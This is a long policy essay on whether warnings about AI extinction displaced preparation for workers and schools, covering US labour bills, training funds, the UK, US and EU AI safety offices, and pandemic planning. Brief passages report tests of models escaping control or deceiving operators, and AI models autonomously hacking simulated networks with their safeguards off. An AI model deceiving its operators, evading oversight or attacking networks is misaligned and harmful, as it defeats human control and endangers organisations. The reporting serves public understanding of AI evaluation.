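On 29 June 2026, the think tank Brookings wrote in *Getting to all-of-the-above* that AI's effect on work was "barely on the policy agenda until this year" in the United States, especially in Washington. Both presidential candidates in 2024 presented themselves as champions of workers but did not address the subject. "Barely" is a fair description if it refers to action, since Biden's 2023 executive order funded no help for workers.

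Brookings offers three explanations: nobody could say clearly what AI was doing to jobs, the economy was strong, and unemployment was low. Warnings about extinction are not among them. Brookings attributes the change in 2026 to public anxiety, a backlash against technology companies, and an election in which both parties were competing for worried voters. It describes the resulting rush of proposals as "a soup, not a plan".

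The evidence on jobs was hard to interpret. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment, cites a November 2025 preprint in which Stanford researchers found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and no change among older workers. The decline is relative to less exposed workers, so it doesn't mean that 16% of these young workers lost their jobs. Other economists dispute that AI caused the decline.

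In July 2026 Liya Palagashvili, an economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told a Senate subcommittee that the figures for young workers looked more like slower hiring than layoffs. She said some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models came out. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that most witnesses played down mass unemployment and worried instead about how people would learn a trade. Ken Clark, who runs a workforce organisation in Indianapolis, thought the greatest long-term risk was losing the career steps where workers gain experience.

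If Palagashvili and Clark are right, America's main safety net, unemployment insurance, is aimed at the wrong people. It pays people who have lost a job, so a graduate who can't get hired usually doesn't qualify.

Layoffs got more attention than slow hiring, but they were hardly better evidence. Meta cited its shift towards AI when it laid off 700 people in March 2026 and another 8,000 in May. Sceptics call such announcements "AI washing", meaning that a company blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

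Given this uncertainty, Congress mostly proposed to measure the problem. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the research organisation GovAI, counts six bills on the subject between March 2025 and March 2026. Their two main aims were better data and support for training, often through pilot schemes. GovAI doubts that employers can reliably say which layoffs AI caused, or that the pilot schemes could expand fast enough in a severe labour market shock.

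The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which the Indiana Republican Jim Banks introduced in December 2025, is typical. It would do the following:

- add questions about AI to federal surveys
- let the Labor Department hire AI experts and require it to set up a research hub
- track how workers move between the jobs that AI affects
- make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff

Data of this kind would help a government aim its support, but it doesn't retrain anyone.

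In his November letter on AI, John Hickenlooper, the Colorado Democrat, offered remedies for catastrophe but none for workers. He wanted more for workers than the letter shows. He is one of the PREPARE Act's main backers, and in July he was also drafting a bill on regional training partnerships.

### What governments have paid for

The table lists the main measures and proposals. Few of those with money behind them are specifically about AI.

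| Measure | Date | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States, federal** | | | |
| Pell Grants for job-training courses of 8 to 14 weeks | Law of July 2025 | Existing student-aid programme | In force from July 2026 |
| AI Action Plan: a labour research hub and retraining pilots | July 2025 | No new money | Instructions to agencies |
| Award to expand apprenticeships | July 2026 | $40 million | Awarded |
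| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | December 2025 | – | Bill, with a hearing in July 2026 |
| Casar bill against mass unemployment | August 2026 | Tax on AI tokens | Bill |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | September 2026 | Payments by AI companies | Bill |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | October 2026 | Companion tax on data centres | Bill |
| **American states** | | | |
| Wisconsin training grants | October 2026 | $6.6 million, from federal funds | Awarded |
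| New Jersey right to retraining | By June 2026 | – | Bills |
| New York FutureWorks Commission | 2026 | – | Drafting recommendations |
| **Other countries** | | | |
| Singapore: training credit for citizens aged 40 and over | May 2024 | S$4,000 each | In force |
| Singapore: payments to people who lose their jobs | April 2025 | Up to S$6,000 each | In force |
| EU: employers must make sure staff understand the AI they use | February 2025 | Employers pay | In force, though the Commission proposed softening it in November 2025 |

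The federal apprenticeship money went to JFF, a national non-profit that works on education and jobs, and its announcement is about apprenticeships in general (JFF, 2026). Pell Grants, the main federal aid for low-income students, were extended to short courses, a change that would have made sense without AI.

Wisconsin's grants cover training in AI and advanced manufacturing. According to the Office of Governor Tony Evers' *Gov. Evers, DWD Announce $6.6 Million in New Grants* (2026), 82 employers will train 3,823 workers, at about $1,700 each. The governor argued that the money would help Wisconsin compete. Because employers run the courses, people who have already lost their jobs are unlikely to benefit much.

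That argument fits the parliamentary speeches, in which investment came up more than twice as often as training. Politicians who funded training tended to talk about economic growth and skills shortages, and rarely about disasters of any kind.

State legislators went furthest on limits to automation. Brookings notes that Illinois passed laws in 2025 against replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals with AI. Since California did so in 2024, states with different political leanings have required human judgement in decisions such as whether a health insurer pays. Legislators have made less progress on a right to retraining. New Jersey legislators have introduced the most bills, and a member of Congress proposed a federal version before the pandemic, so the idea did not originate with the warnings of 2023.

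Singapore has come closest to a complete system for preparing workers. Its SkillsFuture programme has given adults credit for courses since the mid-2010s, long before ChatGPT. The government added a larger credit for people over 40 in 2024 and, in 2025, temporary payments for lower- and middle-income workers who lose their jobs, provided they look for work or train. Singapore also signed the Bletchley declaration on frontier AI risks in 2023, so attention to extreme risk doesn't seem to have distracted it from training workers.

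An EU fund for workers who lose their jobs in large layoffs has covered automation since 2021. In 2025, *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, called on the EU to also test its benefits, schools and tax systems against a scenario in which AI could automate half of all knowledge work within three to five years. But it also reported that EU unemployment was 5.8%, down from 6.0% a year earlier, which makes it harder to persuade finance ministers to prepare for mass unemployment.

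### One unemployment bill and its changing reasons

An American proposal on unemployment insurance shows how one plan can outlast several arguments for it. In April 2021, just after the pandemic had exposed the system's failings, Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet proposed raising benefits, narrowing the differences between states and covering the self-employed. Wyden said the system had been "broken for decades" (Senate Finance Committee, *Wyden, Bennet Unveil Unemployment Insurance Overhaul*, 2021).

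Wyden, Bennet and Beyer tried again to overhaul unemployment insurance on 26 October 2023, four days before Biden signed his order on AI. Fear of extinction from AI was then a prominent subject in Washington, but the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Bennet, Beyer Introduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance* (2023) argued that the country should be ready for a future recession. A third attempt came in July 2025, seven weeks after Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs. Sen. Michael Bennet's *Bennet, Wyden, Beyer Reintroduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance* (2025) still based the case for the bill on recession.

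By 23 October 2026 the argument had changed. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) put AI in the headline, and Wyden spoke of a "looming fear of AI job losses". Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, describes what the new bill would do:

1. Benefits could last 52 weeks instead of the usual 26 once unemployment reached 8.5%. The rate would have to double from its level in June 2026.
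2. People outside the normal system, such as gig workers, could claim a jobseeker's allowance.
3. Workers displaced by technology could receive "transition wages" for up to 26 extra weeks while they retrain.

The transition wages are aimed directly at the effects of automation, so the fear of AI seems to have changed the plan itself as well as how it was promoted. A separate proposal would raise money for workers by taxing data centres and removing some of their tax breaks.

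This fits John Kingdon's account of proposals that exist before a problem brings them attention. A bill on unemployment already existed in 2023, so nobody had to choose between drafting one and drafting a bill on extinction. Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat who led the 2023 and 2025 versions of the unemployment bill in the House, also took the risk of extinction seriously.

The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Senate in October. The midterm results make a vote more likely, but Trump could still veto the bill.

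### Schools

Schools had to respond to AI faster than labour ministries did, because their pupils were using ChatGPT to write essays within weeks of its release. Some governments have since made rules about teaching AI. Beijing's schools have had to teach at least eight hours of AI a year since the autumn of 2025, and a 2024 California law requires the state to consider AI literacy when it next revises its mathematics, science and history frameworks. Other governments have left AI policy to local officials, as Ohio did when it gave every school district until July 2026 to adopt one.

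The AI literacy duty in the EU's AI Act applies to organisations that build or use AI, so a school that uses an AI system must train its staff, though the duty doesn't cover pupils. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament added the duty in 2023, when ChatGPT was changing the negotiations.

Trump signed an executive order on AI education on 23 April 2025, five weeks before Amodei's interview. It set up a task force and a national competition for students, and directed the education secretary to favour teacher training in AI when awarding existing grants. Its main justification is American leadership in technology, and extinction and unemployment play little part.

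Surveys by the research organisation RAND found that 23% of American school districts had trained teachers to use AI by autumn 2023, and 48% had done so a year later. This growth came after the extinction statement, which makes it unlikely that the statement strongly distracted schools. By autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had offered training, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts.

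Some of the money comes from AI companies. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a large teachers' union, announced an academy with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims to reach 400,000 teachers over five years, or less than $60 a teacher. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the extinction statement, so leaders who warned of catastrophe also run companies that fund ordinary preparation. Those companies also stand to gain if teachers know their products.

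There is much less evidence about results. RAND counted the districts that offered training but did not measure what teachers learned. The OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds won't cover AI literacy until 2029. South Korea's experience is a warning against haste. It introduced AI textbooks in March 2025, and its parliament revoked their official status that August after teachers and parents complained.

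The best evidence that preparation matters comes from a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of them an ordinary chatbot during mathematics practice. These pupils solved more practice problems, but on an exam without the chatbot they did 17% worse than pupils who had practised without one. A version that gave teacher-designed hints largely removed the harm. Schools that hand out chatbots without this kind of preparation may therefore harm pupils' learning.

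### Did talk of extinction hold these measures back?

In *The AI Future*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) argues that promises of doom hindered preparation, as did promises of utopia, by using up public attention and legislators' time on unlikely cases. He argues that the results depend on dull decisions about whether licensing boards accept credentials earned with AI, how state workforce agencies redesign training, and how school districts teach writing. "None of that fits neatly into a p(doom) estimate," he writes, using researchers' shorthand for the probability of catastrophe.

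Frazier is right that this work is dull and important, but his evidence that warnings about extreme risk displaced it is thin. His main example is that senators heard extensively about existential risk from the experts Chuck Schumer invited, but only one of Schumer's nine forums was mainly about that. Frazier also counts Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs as doom, although a workforce agency that took the forecast seriously would have a reason to redesign its training.

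Talk of extinction at Senate hearings doesn't take up a school district's time. Frazier's argument would be stronger if it were about money. Districts and workforce agencies need funds and guidance from legislatures, but legislators have limited time.

The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) argues in *VET* that stories of doom may distract people from AI's effects on their health, education and work, and may lead them to reject useful tools. She finds similar faults in hype, which encourages people to trust AI too much. She doesn't test her argument, but the Zurich headline experiments tested part of it and found no consistent effect on concern about present harms.

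The rival explanations do better, partly because they also fit places where few people were talking about extinction.

Brookings' explanations, low unemployment and disputed data, apply to Europe as well. They also explain why worker bills multiplied in 2025 and 2026, when young people were finding it harder to get hired and fear of job losses was rising.

In early 2026 EPI, a think tank close to the trade unions, complained that the Senate had still not considered comprehensive legislation nearly two years after publishing its AI roadmap. Gridlock seems a better explanation for this than attention to catastrophic risk. If concern about catastrophe had crowded out concern about workers, one would expect Congress to have passed laws on catastrophe, but it passed no major law on either.

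*The neglect began earlier.* For decades the main federal programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition was Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for retraining, extended income support and, for older workers, wage insurance. It did not cover jobs lost to software. Congress let it lapse, and the Labor Department stopped accepting new petitions on 1 July 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. Tawil notes that American policymakers had failed to effectively retrain or compensate workers who lost their jobs to robots and trade. Brookings adds that the United States spends little on training for an economy its size and gets a poor return.

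Together these are enough to explain most of the delay, though extinction talk could also have had a smaller effect. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat, may be an example. Like Bernie Sanders, he moved from a proposal to help workers to the ban on superintelligence. His bill against mass unemployment came in August, and the ban in September. Neither man withdrew his earlier proposal.

Other legislators carried on with worker bills through the autumn. On 29 September, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Sen. Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) announced a bill for a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities. Wyden's bill followed in October, and on the same day CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) described a series of recent bills, many of them for training. If the September alarm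 displaced concern for workers in Congress, it did so for a few weeks at most.

Some bills cover both kinds of risk. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, a law firm's guide for employers, notes that the 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June has rules on layoffs and on workers who raise concerns about AI, alongside rules for the most powerful models. That fits the idea that warnings catalyzed practical preparation, though much of what the draft offers workers is monitoring and disclosure, as in the PREPARE Act. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, supporters of a national framework also ask for better data, notice of layoffs linked to AI, and money for AI education.

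### Whether warnings about jobs did more

There is stronger evidence that job-loss warnings influenced worker policy than that catastrophe warnings did. At least four of the six bills that GovAI counted came after Amodei's May 2025 forecast. Nextgov's *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) reported on the December 2025 bills alongside forecasts of job losses, including a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace 6–7% of American workers.

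Amodei's 2025 warning included a proposal similar to one that later appeared in a bill. He suggested a "token tax" on AI companies' revenue. Tokens are the small chunks of text that AI companies process and charge for. Fourteen months later, Rep. Greg Casar introduced a bill that he presented as a response to the threat of mass unemployment (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Its tax on tokens would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Casar may not have taken the idea from Amodei, since Bill Gates had suggested a tax on robots almost a decade earlier, and by 2026 several economists and candidates were discussing taxes on AI.

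Extinction warnings had fewer visible effects of this kind on worker policy, apart from the advisory parts of Biden's order. Politicians seem to respond to a warning mostly with measures on the same subject. If so, the extinction statement was less of a problem for people who wanted retraining in 2023 than the lack of an equally famous statement about jobs.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the job-loss warnings, which came at the same time as large layoffs, a hard job market for graduates and a midterm election. Any of these could have prompted the bills. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, forecasts of automation didn't raise support for retraining, so if the warnings worked, they probably did so by influencing legislators and journalists rather than by raising public demand. None of these bills has become law, so even if Amodei's forecast influenced the agenda, it has not yet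 led to funding for courses.

Governments could have acted despite uncertainty about jobs. Tawil recommends piloting wage insurance and practical training because they would be useful whether job losses come quickly, slowly or hardly at all. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) calls the uncertainty "no excuse" for failing to help workers now. In Fain's *No-Regrets Bets* (2026), Rachel Lipson argues for helping people who are starting their careers, even if the shock turns out to be limited.

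### What employers did with the warnings

Employers heard the same forecasts, and they don't need a law to retrain people. In *What AI 'doom trolling' means for workforce planning*, Dunham (2026) uses "doom trolling" to describe company leaders who predict mass displacement while selling the technology that would cause it. Ravin Jesuthasan, who advises companies on reorganising work at the consultancy Mercer, told Dunham that he took the warnings as a sign of what was possible if managers were careless. He recommends planning by task instead of by job, because a job can keep its title while most of the work in it changes.

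Mercer's survey of nearly 12,000 investors, executives, personnel managers and employees found that the share of employees who worried about losing their job to AI rose from 28% in 2024 to 40% in 2026. It also found that 97% of investors would think worse of a company that failed to organise itself around skills. Few investors would say otherwise, and Mercer sells advice on the subject, so this is weak evidence that companies are training workers.

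Employers' hiring expectations are less reassuring. Brookings cites surveys from 2026 in which 55% of business leaders and 68% of investors expected companies to hire fewer entry-level workers. Some of that may be due to what AI can already do. But a manager who believes that AI will soon do junior work has a reason to stop recruiting juniors before it can. If managers do this, warnings meant to help workers prepare would cause some of the job losses they predict. Nobody seems to have tested this. A test would require comparing companies in the same industry whose managers differed in how seriously they took the forecasts.

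Companies that cut entry-level hiring too early may also be worse off later. Justin Heck, of the group Opportunity@Work, told the Senate subcommittee in July that a firm which automates the demanding parts of its jobs may gain in the short run while dismantling "the pipeline that produces its own future supervisors and managers".

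## Government bodies created to deal with AI risk

Between November 2023 and January 2024, Britain, the United States and the European Union each set up a public office to examine the most advanced AI models. Leaders in all three places had been talking about extreme risk, and some quoted the extinction statement. If the warnings led governments to prepare at all, these offices are the most likely example. But an office that only checks whether a model could cause a catastrophe addresses just the danger in the warnings. To count as evidence that the warnings spurred wider preparation, it must also help with other harms or make other measures easier to adopt.

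### Britain's taskforce and institute

In April 2023, a month after the pause letter and before the extinction statement, Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on the large models behind tools like ChatGPT. Its jobs were to research safety, find uses for AI in public services, and build up Britain's own AI capabilities. When it became the AI Safety Institute that November, it kept only the safety research. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the other two jobs stayed in the science and technology department. So the warnings probably did more to change the taskforce's purpose than to create it, and the work left out of the new body was promoting AI, not tackling bias or job losses.

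On 26 October 2023, Sunak read out the extinction statement in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He said that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the technology's biggest developers were warning about it, and a few minutes later he announced the institute. A warning and a public body rarely appear this close together. He also told people not to lose sleep over extinction, and promised that the institute would look at "social harms like bias and misinformation" as well as the most extreme risks.

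The founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), begins with ChatGPT, which the minister, Michelle Donelan, called a "Sputnik moment". It set four priorities for testing AI models:

1. whether they could help people commit cybercrime, make weapons or spread disinformation
2. their effects on society, including privacy, biased decisions and discrimination
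3. how easily someone could break their safeguards
4. whether they could escape human control, for example by deceiving their operators or copying themselves

Jobs are missing from that list, although Donelan wrote in the foreword that AI could change labour markets faster than any earlier technology. The institute also had no legal powers. It was "not a regulator", would not certify any model as safe, and relied on companies for access.

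Early in 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and hoped for a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In July 2026, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, responsibility for it moved from the science department to a new office serving the prime minister and Cabinet.

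### The American and European offices

Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London on 1 November 2023, in the speech where she argued for a wider meaning of "existential". The Commerce Department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. President Biden's executive order, signed two days before the speech, had defined the models that most worried the government, including those that might help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks and those capable of "the evasion of human control or oversight". Congress gave the institute up to $10 million for 2024. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release.

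The institute outlasted the order, but in June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He kept its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and added the tasks of assessing foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign regulation. This is close to Anthony Downs's prediction that agencies set up by governments in a burst of public alarm tend to survive, though not necessarily with their original purpose.

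The warnings had less to do with the creation of Europe's AI Office, which the European Commission set up in January 2024 to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models such as GPT-4. National governments had already added such models to the draft law in December 2022, before the pause letter. Even so, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. The final law's preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks from the most powerful models, alongside harmful bias, disinformation and loss of privacy.

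| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | AI Office |
| Legal powers over companies | None | None | Can demand information and fine companies |
| Money | About £66 million a year by 2025 | Up to $10 million in 2024 | Mostly from existing digital budgets |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 | A few dozen by early 2025 | 140 planned in 2024 |

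The European office is the only one of the three that can compel companies to act, and its enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026. It also has the broadest remit. One of its five original units deals with AI safety, and the others cover enforcing the Act, research, innovation and socially useful applications.

### A hacking test and ordinary cyber defence

The British institute's work on hacking is the clearest case of a body set up with extreme risks in mind also helping with everyday ones. Its researchers build simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and test how far AI models get when attacking them. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises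 British organisations on cyberattacks.

On 1 December the AI Security Institute published results for its hardest test network, Zero Energy, which had stronger security than the others and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start, so a criminal using the public version against a well-run company would have a harder time.

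The NCSC published its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the same day. The agency said that progress in AI had changed the risk for all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it advised them to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. A hospital that does this is also better protected against human criminals, whether or not anyone ever loses control of an AI.

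But publishing advice doesn't guarantee protection. A local council with two IT staff may be unable to update everything within hours, however alarming the test. Stan (2026) reported in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* that the government responded to that problem in October by promising £60 million for AI-assisted cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy. It promised another £65 million for monitoring diseases and developing medical countermeasures, which would be useful in a natural epidemic.

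### Effects on society, jobs and schools

The institute also funds research on the effects of AI spreading through society. In 2024 it launched an £8.5 million grant programme for what it called systemic AI safety, with up to £200,000 per project in the first round. It invited proposals on deepfakes, misinformation and what might go wrong if banks, hospitals or energy companies came to depend on AI. These topics go well beyond extinction, but £8.5 million is only about an eighth of what the institute was receiving each year by 2025, and the grants pay for studies rather than services.

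*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well chatbots changed the political opinions of nearly 77,000 British adults. Regulators and election officials can use this research now, although it has nothing to do with rogue superintelligence.

None of the three offices runs a job centre, pays benefits, retrains workers or teaches children. The AI Office enforces a law that covers AI in hiring and education, but national authorities do most of the enforcement in those areas. In Britain, someone turned down for a job by biased software can't complain to the institute. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a minister told a committee that the institute complements existing regulators and talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator. This gives regulators better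 technical advice but no more inspectors.

### The narrower remit

In October 2023, before the institute opened, Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaints that the government focused too much on speculative catastrophes and too little on existing harms. The institute's founding paper partly addressed this criticism by including discrimination among the things to test for.

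In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The department of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was deeply concerned that bias had been cut from the institute's scope. Kyle said its work wouldn't change.

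Kyle had a point about societal research, since the institute published its study of political persuasion after the name change. But the institute dropped addressing discrimination from its stated purposes. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that an institute built around extreme risk would neglect bias can fairly claim to have been right.

The timing is evidence against the idea that talk of extinction led the British government to drop bias from the institute's remit. The remit included bias in November 2023, when the first wave of warnings was at its height. The government removed it fifteen months later, when American worry about extinction had fallen to its lowest level in YouGov's polls. Governments were by then competing for AI investment, and the Trump administration was attacking work on bias as censorship. Three days before Kyle's announcement, Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit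 in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The American institute changed its name four months after the British one, and in July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk.

Warnings about extinction might still have made it easier for ministers to remove discrimination from the institute's remit. They had also founded it to study weapons and loss of control, so they could describe those remaining subjects as its core work. If they had founded it mainly to tackle discrimination, they could hardly have removed that subject and kept the institute.

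The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. That November the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants or grades pupils, until as late as December 2027. The Commission's reasons were that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready and that European businesses were complaining about the cost of regulation. These reasons have little to do with extinction, so the delay doesn't clearly show that concern about extreme risk crowded out protection from present harms, even though the rules on the most powerful models went ahead first.

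### Whether money or staff moved

If the new offices took money from other preparation, the budgets of the agencies responsible for workers, schools and civil rights should show some sign of it. US budgets are a reasonable test because Congress passed the 2023 budget in December 2022, before the pause letter, and the 2024 budget in March 2024, after the first wave of warnings.

| US body or programme | 2023 | 2024 |
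|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | – | Up to $10 million |
| NIST as a whole | $1.63 billion | $1.46 billion |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | $455 million | $455 million |
| Education Department's Office for Civil Rights | $140 million | $140 million |
| Main federal job-training grants to states | $2.9 billion | $2.9 billion |

The agencies that deal with discrimination and retraining got no budget increase, which was a small cut after inflation. But Congress had agreed in June 2023 to cap most domestic spending as part of a deal on the national debt, and the cap also limited the budgets of agencies that had no connection with AI. The institute's $10 million was about 2% of the employment commission's budget and 0.3% of the training grants, so it could not have cost either of them much. If it displaced anything, it was probably other research at NIST, whose overall budget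 fell by a tenth.

The larger losses came in 2025, when the Trump administration closed seven of the twelve regional offices of the Education Department's Office for Civil Rights as part of an effort to dismantle the department. The AI institute lost its name and part of its purpose during the same period.

British spending figures strengthen the critics' case. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, told ministers in 2023 that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million a year since 2016. By 2025 the AI institute was receiving nearly four times as much. The government did give existing regulators money to prepare for AI in February 2024, but they had to share £10 million between them.

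The freeze began seven years before anyone in government quoted the extinction statement, so the warnings didn't cause it. They may have helped it continue, because a government that has just spent £100 million on AI safety can say it is dealing with AI. But there is no record of ministers refusing the commission money for that reason.

One British body did lose ground as the taskforce rose. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that had published a long review of biased algorithms in 2020, lost its advisory board in September 2023, and the government renamed it a few months later. The institute's founding paper still names the centre as a source of expertise on societal impacts, but ministers had plainly moved their attention elsewhere. This is the closest British case of crowding out, though it involved a board of outside advisers and not a transfer of staff or funds.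 The institute recruited its early researchers largely from universities and AI companies, and few of them would otherwise have worked in a job centre or an equality regulator.

In February 2024, as the AI Office was starting work, EU leaders cut the yearly ceiling of the fund for workers who lose their jobs in large layoffs from €186 million to €30 million, in 2018 prices. The cut, which was not attributed to AI safety, was part of a budget revision that paid mainly for aid to Ukraine, and countries had been claiming much less than the ceiling allowed.

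### Britain's plans in autumn 2026

The British government had already moved AI closer to the centre of government when the second wave of warnings came. On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon's post, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the warnings in Parliament. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, agreed that AI threatens national security and pointed out that his AI minister now attends Cabinet. Burnham had made that change in July, so Coxon's post did not prompt it.

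In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out an extra £120 million for the institute, £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defence. It also included £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs and how the country should prepare. Even over four years, the jobs research would receive £40 million, less than a tenth of the £415 million for security.

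That comparison makes the package look lopsided. It is probably a fair guide to what ministers found urgent about AI, but it is a poor guide to total spending on workers, most of which lies outside any AI package. The £10 million for jobs was also new, and ministers announced it alongside the security money. If alarm about catastrophe had pushed workers out of the Budget, one would expect that £10 million to have been dropped.

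On 29 November the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham that there were "no known methods" for making sure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Warnings from outside government had helped to create the institute, and three years later its leaders were warning the prime minister themselves. They have access to evidence that campaigners lack, but their budget also depends on ministers continuing to think the risk serious.

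Burnham published the letter the next day and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for it:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in
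- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Jobs and schools aren't among the four, although the committee's remit also includes making the most of AI's opportunities, which could lead it to either subject. Parliament was already pressing ministers on jobs before the September warnings. In July, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered questions for the Business and Trade Committee's inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

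In the same announcement, Burnham addressed a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and runs Britain's job centres. He said the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, and he ordered a review of every department's defences. The institute has no say in how job centres help people who lose work to AI, but its research on hacking is directly relevant to keeping the centres' systems running.

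The compact is so far only a proposal, and the United States may not want it. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Burnham proposed common global principles at the United Nations in September, hours after Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence".

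## Pandemic warnings before COVID-19 and what they built

The public offices that test AI models are only about three years old, so it is too early to tell whether they will last. Pandemic planning has a longer record. For years before 2020, scientists and officials warned that a new virus could kill millions, and governments spent billions of dollars in response. COVID-19 then showed how much of that preparation was still in place.

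### Bird flu and the American plan of 2005

By the autumn of 2005, H5N1 bird flu had infected about 120 people in Asia and killed about half of them. It rarely passed from one person to another, but virologists feared that it could mutate to do so. On 1 November President George W. Bush presented a national strategy and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. The main items, from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2005) and an article in Time, were:

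| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| Growing vaccine in cell cultures | $2.8 billion |
| Buying flu vaccine | $1.519 billion |
| Stockpiling antiviral drugs | $1.029 billion |
| Developing new treatments and vaccines | $800 million |
| Preparing federal, state and local government | $644 million |
| Detecting and containing outbreaks before they spread worldwide | $251 million |

The largest item was meant to remove a bottleneck in vaccine production. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in chicken eggs, which takes months, and the Congressional Research Service (2005) warned that a shortage of vaccine would limit any response for several years. Officials hoped that by 2011 they could vaccinate the whole population within six months of an outbreak. In the meantime, they would rely partly on 81 million courses of antiviral drugs. According to California Healthline's *Bush Releases $7.1B Pandemic Flu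 Preparation Plan*, states were to buy 31 million of those courses and pay 75% of the cost, so people's protection depended partly on what their state could afford.

Bush's officials already had a draft plan, which the health department had published in August 2004. Hurricane Katrina, two months before the speech, had made the government look badly unprepared. This fits John Kingdon's account of policymaking well, because a proposal already existed when a frightening problem and a political motive arose.

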